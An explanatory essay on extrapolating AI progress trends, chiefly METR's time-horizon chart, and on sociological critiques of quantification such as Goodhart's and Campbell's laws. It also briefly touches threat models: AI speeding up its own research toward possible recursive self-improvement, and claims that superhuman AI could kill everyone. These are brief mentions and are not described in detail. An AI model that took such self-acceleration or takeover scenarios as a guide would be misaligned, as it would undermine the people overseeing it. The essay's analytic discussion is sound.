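# Trend Extrapolation and the Critique of Numbers in AI Forecasting

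## The curves and the two communities that read them

Trend extrapolation in AI forecasting means plotting past measurements of AI systems, fitting a line to them and extending it into future years. Many people who forecast this way work on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. Other scholars, mostly in AI ethics and the social study of science, distrust the practice. They ask who made the measurements, for what purpose, and what happens once people start to care about the scores.

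The best-known chart comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times people on tasks, mostly in programming, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR plots this time horizon against each model's release date. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days among models released since 2023 (METR, 2026).

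Readers draw very different conclusions from METR's chart. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The writer Nathan Witkin quotes that line to attack it, and concludes in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn "almost nothing" from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. Witkin points out that METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's contacts, paid them by the hour, and ended up with roughly three timings per task.

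METR's November 2026 update offers evidence to both extrapolators and doubters. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in its title that the capabilities that matter for AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. Doubters will point to the models' attempts to design new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. Extrapolators will point to the past year's improvement on such work, which METR rated "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and "borderline above the bar" for newer models.

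### Benchmarks, computation and straight lines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so models that attempt the same set get comparable scores, at least for those tasks. METR's set grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. Any fixed set runs out of hard tasks as models improve, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

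Training computation is the amount of arithmetic done to train a model, which grows with the number of chips and how long they run. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside the model so that it gradually gets better at predicting text or performing tasks. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data or training computation.

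Quantities like time horizon and computation have grown exponentially, which is hard to show on an ordinary graph. The table gives the height of each point on two hand-drawn graphs of a task length that starts at 5 minutes and doubles every 131 days.

| Days elapsed | Task length | Ordinary axis (1 cm = 20 minutes) | Logarithmic axis (2 cm = one doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 min | 0.25 cm | 0 cm |
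| 131 | 10 min | 0.5 cm | 2 cm |
| 262 | 20 min | 1 cm | 4 cm |
| 393 | 40 min | 2 cm | 6 cm |
| 524 | 80 min | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| 655 | 160 min | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 786 | 320 min | 16 cm | 12 cm |

On the ordinary axis, the first doubling adds a quarter of a centimetre and the sixth adds eight. The early points are squashed along the bottom, and the curve seems to take off shortly before the graph ends, whatever the end date. On the logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so every doubling adds two centimetres and the points form a straight line. The length after t days is T = T₀ · 2^(t/d), where T₀ is the starting length and d is the doubling time in days. Taking logarithms gives log₂ T = log₂ T₀ + t/d, which is a line with slope 1/d.

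The invented series is not far from the real one. METR's January 2026 estimates ran from 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about six and a half doublings, though the interval around the Opus figure stretched from 170 to 729 minutes. (METR corrected a fitting mistake that March, so its later figures differ.)

People sometimes get log plots backwards. In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay on METR's chart, and one commenter wrote that an ordinary axis would reduce the chart to "steady incremental gains". In fact, the ordinary axis produces the alarming upward sweep.

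The geometry also explains much of the quarrel over Witkin's essay. If METR's human timings all ran ten times too long, correcting them would divide every horizon by ten, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. The line would then reach any given height 3.3 doublings later, or about fourteen months at 131 days each. Because that delay is short, defenders of the chart give little weight to complaints about the human testers.

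Witkin replies that the errors are probably not uniform. Specialists might finish the long tasks far faster than METR's testers did, and the short ones only slightly faster. Correcting for that would shorten the long tasks' estimated times proportionally more than the short ones' and flatten the trend line. If true task length grew only as the 0.8 power of METR's figure, each measured doubling would correspond to a 1.74-fold increase in true length, and the doubling time would increase from 131 days to 164.

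ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, has since checked part of this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) carries the uncertainty in the human timings through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Witkin's complaint therefore seriously weakens a claim like "this model can do five-hour tasks" but, so far, does much less to weaken a claim about pace. The check reuses the same testers, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to see whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. Doing so could change the doubling time.

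Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications of task length, but not necessarily equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold jumps cover the same distance on the chart. On that estimate, part of the rise in horizons from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 required little improvement in the models, unlike the rise since then.

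METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal axis showing calendar years, so a straight line on it means growth that compounds over time. Scaling laws usually appear on graphs where both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis might show computation, with each step to the right meaning ten times more. A straight line on such a graph is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by the same proportion. If that proportion were 10 percent, ten times the computation would leave 90 percent of the error, a hundred times would leave 81 percent, and a thousand times would leave 73 percent. Each further improvement takes a multiple of the computation needed for the one before. This is a different pattern from the compounding growth on METR's chart, but someone told only that "the line is straight" could take it to mean either.

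### How a community comes to know things

Science and technology studies, or STS, is the social and historical study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology. Its practitioners observe laboratories, read grant files and track how instruments are used. In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor set out one of its founding rules, symmetry, which is to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Finding a social cause for a belief therefore does not refute it, since a correct forecast also has funders and a receptive audience.

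The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina introduced the idea of an epistemic culture, the shared practices by which a community decides what counts as knowledge. Her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in enormous collaborations and spent much of their effort understanding their detector and its errors. The biologists worked in small groups at the bench, and when a procedure failed, they tended to vary it and try again rather than look for the cause. Both groups did good science, but they had quite different rules for when to believe a result.

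Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues applied the concept to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the community's web forums, takes a job building language models to reduce their risks, and only later notices how much one community has shaped these choices. They then examine four sites where that community produces knowledge and recruits members: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. When Ahmed presented the work in progress, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, announced it as a study of a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

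In Ahmed and colleagues' account, forecasting holds a community together as well as being a way to find things out. A predicted date for very capable AI can also be a reason to change careers or fund a prize. That description seems right, but they study how the community develops and maintains itself, which does not settle whether its forecasts come true. They also deliberately leave out parallel communities, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed or more value-laden than, say, AI ethics.

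Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It also reports that METR grew out of another safety non-profit and has hired former Coefficient employees. Researchers often post their work on forums because even a fast conference takes about three months. They lose scrutiny by strangers, but the work still gets some scrutiny. For example, METR publishes its code and data, and somebody on a forum went through them and recalculated its trend outside any journal review.

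The critics have institutions as well. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue on "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". In *Introduction for the special issue*, the editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. A journal issue with a position can still be right about the industry, but here too readers should ask how the editors chose their evidence.

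### Ethics, safety and two sorts of doubt

AI ethics researchers mostly study harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination by hiring software. AI safety researchers mostly worry about catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. The division between the two fields is partly a matter of habit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the obvious definition of safety research, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, clashes with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Under that definition, an audit of biased hiring software would count as safety research.

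Wang (2024) finds the same ambiguity in policy in *Contesting AI Safety*. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as a matter of audits, data use and discrimination, while California's bill SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and large financial damage. A model could meet the standards in either document and fail those in the other. Wang asks "safety for whom?", and Lazar and Nelson ask a similar question in the title of *AI safety on whose terms?*. People who raise this question about safety tend to raise it about numbers too.

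Technical skeptics doubt that AI is advancing as fast as extrapolators think, but they accept tests, forecasts and bets as ways to find out. Marcus, one of these skeptics, grants for the sake of argument in the May 2026 essay that METR made its graph carefully, then objects that a 50 percent success rate shows little about reliability and that early doublings rarely last. Marcus also forecasts that Anthropic's model Mythos would score under 20 percent, perhaps under 10, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. One published score could prove that forecast wrong. A year earlier, *The latest AI scaling graph*, which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, called METR's collection of tasks "potentially very valuable" but rejected the conclusions people drew from it.

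The writer Ramez Naam goes further and asks for more numbers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of their internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those ratios are less precise than they look because they depend on Naam's conversion from a general capability index into METR's hours. A better conversion or another company's records could change Naam's mind.

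Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who are critical of quantification and among the best-known critics of the AI industry, read the year's announcements as marketing. In an essay whose English title is *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) object that phrases such as "rogue model" shift responsibility from the company to its product. Benchmark scores cannot settle that objection. They also say that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they seemed, a factual claim that mathematicians can check.

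Many people depart from their camp's usual views. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the time horizon paper's main authors complains that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, ran Witkin's attack on METR. Witkin is also hard to place. Most of the essay is about sampling and pay, and Witkin ends by telling readers to look for better information, as a technical skeptic would. But Witkin also thinks the chart spread because it lent "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative", and a larger sample of programmers would not resolve that objection.

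## The case for extending trend lines

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, writes in *Straight lines on graphs* (2026) that most people, including those who now trust trend lines, start out suspicious of them and have the intuition "beaten into them". They learn it from experience rather than debate, by guessing how AI will develop, usually without writing the guess down, and repeatedly noticing that the line did better. Becker seems to be describing personal experience, and doubts that a blog post can convey it.

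This evidence is selective, because people whose guesses beat the trend line had no reason to convert or to write an essay about it. People also misremember guesses they never recorded. Still, someone has good reason to start trusting a method that keeps predicting better than they do.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, makes the case more combatively in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). Schrittwieser compares people who say that AI has stalled with those who dismissed Covid in early 2020 while cases were doubling. The essay extrapolates from METR's trend line and an OpenAI comparison of models with professionals, and predicts that models will work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

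Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, had made a longer version of the case in June 2024. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Believing this, Aschenbrenner writes, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training computation had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2, and better algorithms were reducing the computation needed for a given result at about the same pace. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute" that grows tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. (Aschenbrenner's headline figure is 100,000-fold, which takes the upper end of the chapter's range for computation.) Aschenbrenner adds further gains from "unhobbling", meaning tools and further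 training that get more use out of a model.

None of the three sets the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. The trend has survived several changes in how companies build AI.
2. The inputs that drive it are still growing.
3. People's intuitions about AI have a worse record than the line.
4. So continuation is the default, and anyone who predicts a break has to say what will cause it.

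### What the line has survived

The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates of how long a programmer would need for the tasks that leading models can do. The estimate was 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is about ten and a half doublings, and training methods changed during that time. OpenAI's o1 was its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. Companies train such models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Someone who correctly predicted in 2023 that the older methods would yield diminishing gains could still have been wrong about the trend line.

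But the trend steepened on three of the four capability measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), including METR's time horizon. Epoch compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data, using it to predict later models, then adding one more data point and repeating the exercise. On those three measures, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted better than the other curves, including a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the rest. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

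An upward bend means faster progress, but it also weakens the case for extending the trend line. If a change of method can more than double the slope, then the slope depends on the method, and the next change (or the lack of one) could lower it again. One can still claim that progress has so far kept up at least its earlier pace.

Becker also starts from the assumption that models improve at a similar rate on all kinds of work, even though they are much better at some than others. On this assumption, capabilities double every three to seven months even in writing quality or research taste. The support comes from two METR colleagues, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, who estimated time horizons in several domains. Models were far worse at operating a computer by sight than at programming, but their time horizons grew at very similar rates.

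Epoch is more cautious because its three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests. That result is still compatible with Becker's view, because a model can be far behind on a skill and be improving at the usual rate. Settling the question would take repeated measurements of judgment over several years, which nobody has yet.

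### Inputs and intuitions

Aschenbrenner saw that training data might run short. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and a simple clean-up of a large web archive leaves only about 30 trillion. Companies can reuse text, but the benefit is gone by about the sixteenth pass. Aschenbrenner conceded that progress would plateau without something new. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that expecting researchers to find something new was just faith.

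It was faith, but reasoning models arrived within months. Kannegieter had also written that language models cannot reason, which now looks wrong. Extrapolators tend to conclude that people should discount any prediction that progress will stall. It seems safer to conclude only that an obstacle to one method is weak evidence about the trend while thousands of well-funded people are looking for another method.

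Computation is easier to forecast. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count it among the inputs with real predictive signal, because it follows from hardware economics and investors' bets. Its current growth rate may not last, however. A contribution to a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, treats the growth in training computation as secure only until 2026, when builders were due to finish the first one-gigawatt sites. Becker, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin built a model in which all algorithmic progress ultimately depends on computation, so a slowdown in computation substantially delays AI milestones. Becker now suspects that AI will pass remarkable milestones before any such slowdown matters.

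One reason to extend trend lines is that AI may have become an input to its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work probably accounts for most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The case for growing inputs is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, but outsiders cannot check an important part of it.

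The best-known evidence against relying on intuition is MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5 percent. By mid-2022 they solved 50 percent, which was above the top of the range that professional forecasters had given, and machine learning researchers had expected even less progress. Aschenbrenner sees this as a case of people not trusting the trend. Yet "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, had extended a trend, and the one it extended rose too slowly. "If scaling trends continue", it said, making models bigger would not be a practical route to strong mathematical reasoning, and the field would probably need new algorithms.

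Extending the trend line worked well in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls some fairly compelling arguments for a leap that year, perhaps to an eight-hour time horizon by August. Companies did scale up reinforcement learning and complete much larger training runs, but progress was only somewhat faster than its historical rate.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, describes a case from early 2026 in which the trend line, by contrast, looked too low. In January, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 because she suspected that progress had sped up. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and by March both forecasts looked too low. Cotra's judgment had moved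 the forecast in the right direction, but not far enough. These few cases suggest that people forecast better when they adjust the trend line modestly than when they ignore it.

Assuming that a trend will continue is a sensible default for next year, but a much weaker one for the next decade. Suppose, for illustration, that a trend has a 15 percent chance of breaking in any given year. It then has an 85 percent chance of lasting one year but only a 44 percent chance of lasting five. On these numbers, someone who predicts a stall next spring needs to explain why, while someone who expects a break at some point in the next five years is more likely right than wrong. People who expect an S-curve, in which growth flattens towards a ceiling, would put the yearly risk higher.

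### Rough numbers and written guesses

The argument comes naturally to people who already put numbers on their beliefs, as many writers on LessWrong and neighbouring blogs do. Scott Alexander defended the habit in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. It describes a student who refuses in class to say how likely a computer is to break down in a given month, because any figure would be made up. Alexander answers that an estimate of 5 percent still gives the listener some information, even if the true figure is 20 percent.

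Alexander uses a well-known problem about breast cancer screening to answer a stronger objection, that a made-up number beats no information but not good judgment. In the usual version, 1 percent of the women have cancer, and the test flags 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who do not. Out of 10,000 women, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags about 950, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer. Most doctors say about 80 percent. A doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3 percent instead of 1 would calculate about 20 percent, which is wrong but much closer than the doctors' gut feeling.

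The example works because the doctor knows the formula and only has to guess an input. AI forecasters often have to guess the formula too, which makes a made-up number harder to justify.

Alexander accepts some limits. He thinks writers should label invented numbers as invented and use intuition to check a calculation's conclusion, for example if it implies they should give everything they own to a cult. One reader of his essay complained that anybody who hears "0.05" will assume it came from a technical manual. Another asked for a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the guesses to see whether the conclusion changes. ErnestScribbler did roughly this with METR's human timings. Arachne's *Number and numbness*, an essay on data journalism, attacks the community's whole attitude to numbers and argues that revering them is no substitute for moral and political thinking. This seems right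 about what people should want from AI, but less relevant to when a given capability will arrive.

Covid gave people with these habits a vivid example. In Uni Nova's *Even mathematicians sometimes get it wrong*, the mathematician Helmut Harbrecht calculates that if each infected person infects 3.5 others within four days, one case leads to about 12 new ones after eight days, almost 43 after twelve and more than 1,800 after 24. Anyone reassured by the 43 cases had misread the curve, and Schrittwieser thinks people make the same error when they conclude from a chatbot's mistakes that AI progress has plateaued.

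The analogy is weaker than it looks. Epidemiologists knew why cases doubled, so they also knew what would end the doubling. Harbrecht's sum, for example, applies only while the population is not yet immune. Nobody has an equally good account of why time horizons double, so nobody can use one to work out when the doubling will stop.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski draws a more modest lesson from the pandemic, which is that people should write down what they expect and later compare it with what happened. Kucharski wishes politicians and commentators had done this routinely. Cotra's January forecast is a good example because it gave a range (15 to 40 hours, from the 20th to the 80th percentile) that readers could compare with the result. But Sarma and colleagues complain that AI forecasting still has too few resolved predictions to show whose probabilities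 deserve trust.

### From a height to a consequence

Even if the line continues, somebody still has to say what happens when it reaches a given height, and this is the weakest step in the argument. One of the clearest statements of the problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are more worried about AI than almost anyone. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everybody. The book's online supplement has a page titled *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, and its answer is no.

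Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a trend line which has held steady for many years will often hold for another year or two. They use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to illustrate the difficulty of forecasting abilities from such a line. Forecasters can project perplexity quite well, but they cannot tell how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess without running it. Nor does anyone know where on the graph an AI becomes able to kill everyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares give no dates in their book and argue for the danger on other grounds.

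Aschenbrenner bridged this gap by likening GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, so that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a PhD. Kannegieter objected that high schoolers could do many jobs that GPT-4 could not, while GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most high schoolers cannot. Kannegieter's examples of what models get wrong are out of date, but the objection to putting children and models on one scale still holds. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was flawed but kept using it. The forecast also depends on equal distances along the trend line bringing equal gains in ability, and Fithian found that they do not, even on METR's chart.

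METR uses hours partly to solve the problem, since an employer can make sense of "a task that takes a programmer five hours" but not of a perplexity score. Even so, the consequences could be larger or smaller than the number of hours suggests.

Cotra explains how they could be larger. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among ten people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project splits fairly well, and a project that takes many person-months may be mostly a set of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If so, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some models assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But it might work for a surprising amount of software.

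Naam's comparison with company records suggests that the consequences could be smaller. It gives the best models of 1 September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours on benchmark tasks at an 80 percent success rate, compared with about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Much of a researcher's work lacks the clear instructions and checkable answers that benchmark tasks have. With a gap this wide, even a perfect forecast of METR's chart could badly mislead someone who wanted to know when a company will need fewer engineers.

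### Which line to extend

Forecasters also choose which trend to continue. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues that METR's chart points to human-level AI some time in the 2030s, or by 2040. *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence before 2030 by assuming that AI will greatly speed up AI research, and the post objects that this "is no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs argument". Programmers were already using AI help between 2023 and 2025, so METR's trend may include some of that speed-up, and adding it again would count it twice.

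Even a forecaster who only extends the trend has to choose a slope. METR first estimated that time horizons double every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revised estimates, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. METR's estimate of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, is between the two. The table starts from a five-hour time horizon and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

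| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach a working month | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 3.5 months | 10.8-fold | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

Forecasters can also extend the acceleration itself. After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. People who all say they are just continuing the trend can therefore arrive at dates from 2027 to 2040.

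For short forecasts, extrapolators have a good reply to their critics. They can test the candidate curves on data not used to fit them, as Epoch AI did. Epoch chose six months as its main test distance before comparing the results, which made it harder to favour a curve after the fact. But on each of the accelerating measures, several upward-bending curves did well, and Epoch could not pin down a growth rate. Curves that are far apart by 2030 can be almost indistinguishable six months out, so this test gives little guidance on which of them to trust for five years.

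Becker makes a more modest case for trend lines, which is that they give people a common way to disagree even when they settle nothing. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning has permanently raised the pace can say by how much, and someone who expects computation to run short can say when the slope should fall. This works only if both commit to their predictions before the data come in. A forecaster who switches to a steeper line after every fast year, and has never said what would justify switching back, can make almost any result look like the trend continuing. This is easy to do by accident with METR's chart, because by Becker's count it has only about 20 effective data points.

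## The case for distrusting the numbers

Critics of quantification ask where the data came from, while extrapolators argue about which line to draw through it. The critics want to know who wanted a number, what they had to ignore to get it, and how people behaved once it mattered. Most of their ideas predate modern AI and come from studies of dams, law schools, classrooms and central banks.

### Why officials turn to numbers

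In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials and professions bind themselves to strict rules of calculation because outsiders distrust their judgment, not because they want to imitate physics or because the rules lead to better decisions. A respected engineer can simply say that a dam is worth building, but an engineer under attack needs a procedure that would give anyone the same answer.

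Porter's best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the book's chapter on it, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. A 1936 law then allowed new flood-control projects only if the Corps found that their benefits exceeded their costs.

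Porter (1996) explains in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that the law changed little by itself and that the pressure came from powerful opponents. Electricity companies, which regarded public dams as creeping socialism, complained that the Corps ignored how power use varies through the day. Railways disputed its forecasts of canal freight. These opponents rarely won, but they made the Corps explain its sampling methods and interest rates to Congress.

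The worst fight was between two government agencies, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on California's Kings River. A presidential directive awarded the job according to the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control, but the agencies counted benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid a repeat, the government pushed for uniform methods and increasingly hired academic economists to apply them.

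Porter sees strict calculation as a sign of weakness, not as a power grab by technocrats. Leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures mislead people without an expert's interpretation, but regulators largely overruled them. Parapsychology was one of the first fields in psychology to adopt statistical tests; its claims were so suspect that it needed any evidence of objectivity it could find.

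Rules also protect people. In the interview *The Greatest Number*, Florin and Porter discuss what happens when welfare officials rely on their own sense of need. Porter worries that officials may help people near to them and neglect those they see as different.

In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) finds Porter's pattern in machine learning. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter dismissing speech recognition researchers as "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" and discouraging further funding. Over the next two decades the field recovered by agreeing on shared tasks, separate test data and automatic scores. Funders who could not judge the theories could see the scores improve. Researchers resented the tests at first, but later began running them themselves after every change to a model.

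This history supports the extrapolators more than one might expect, because the field adopted benchmarks to guard against hype. Without them, outsiders would again have to rely on the engineers' own claims.

### One scale for unlike things

To decide whether a dam is worth building, someone has to measure flooded farms and cheap electricity on one scale, usually money. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) call this comparison of different things by a common metric "commensuration" and analyse it as a form of power. Their article opens with a college that gave its professors generous raises. Some professors offered to share the money with the college's poorly paid staff, but the administrators refused because magazines rank colleges partly on professors' salaries.

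Some people reject the common scale itself. Espeland studied the proposed Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Fort McDowell reservation. Planners tried to weigh the land against other costs and benefits, but many of the Yavapai who lived there said no sum of money could represent its value. A more accurate valuation would not have met their objection, because they were not asking for a higher price.

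A benchmark that averages several tasks raises a smaller version of the problem. GLUE, a set of nine language tests, gave each model a single score by averaging the nine with equal weights, a choice Campolo calls somewhat arbitrary. The weights can decide which model wins. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in law, while model B scores 70 and 66. With equal weights, A wins 70 to 68. If law counts double, B wins 67 to 63. More testing cannot show which weighting is right, because that depends on what the model will be used for.

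But if models improve on every part of a test, their total score rises whatever the weights. The weights affect only how the models rank and how fast the total rises. The objection to commensuration is therefore much stronger against the claim that "this is the most intelligent model" than against the claim that "models are improving".

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied commensuration in international organisations in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016). She examined the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. A country's tier depends heavily on how it treats trafficking as a crime, including its laws and prosecutions, which officials can count. It is harder to count how poverty and migration rules push people into exploitative work. *Justice in the Vernacular*, an article from a symposium in Merry's honour, describes a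 paradox in which the measures become more precise as their variables lose touch with everyday conflicts. AI testers are also tempted to measure what is easy to score, since a computer can mark a sum more easily than a piece of advice.

### What people do once a number counts

Most American educators dislike the college and graduate school rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*, but they cannot safely ignore them. In *Rating the Rankings*, Espeland and Sauder (2009) describe reactions ranging from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of being fired. In a 2007 article on law schools, the two sociologists called the general pattern reactivity, meaning that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them.

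Law school rankings are partly self-fulfilling. U.S. News asks academics and lawyers to rate schools, including many they barely know, so they rely on reputations that earlier rankings helped to create. Strong applicants then choose the higher-ranked school, which makes the ranking more accurate than it was.

Schools also shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high scores on the entrance test. Some admitted weaker scorers as part-time students, whom U.S. News did not count at the time, and some gave their jobless graduates temporary work to raise the school's employment rate. U.S. News and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on which jobs counted, and schools looked for new loopholes.

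The economist Charles Goodhart saw a similar problem in British monetary policy. In the early 1970s, economists had found an apparently stable relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, and policymakers hoped to use it to control the growth of money. The relation broke down when they tried. Goodhart's law, from 1975, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Campolo quotes the better-known wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

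The psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity they wanted to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, that paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

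Both things can happen in AI. A company that trains a model on leaked test questions is doing what the Texarkana contractors did, and its score is worth little. A company might also train hard on programming because programming scores sell models. Its models may then become very good programmers, while their scores say less than they used to about other kinds of work. Nobody has cheated, but a forecaster who treats the programming score as a sign of general progress will go wrong. (Some scholars go further and argue that a forecast like Moore's law helped to bring about the progress it described.)

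### The same arguments applied to AI

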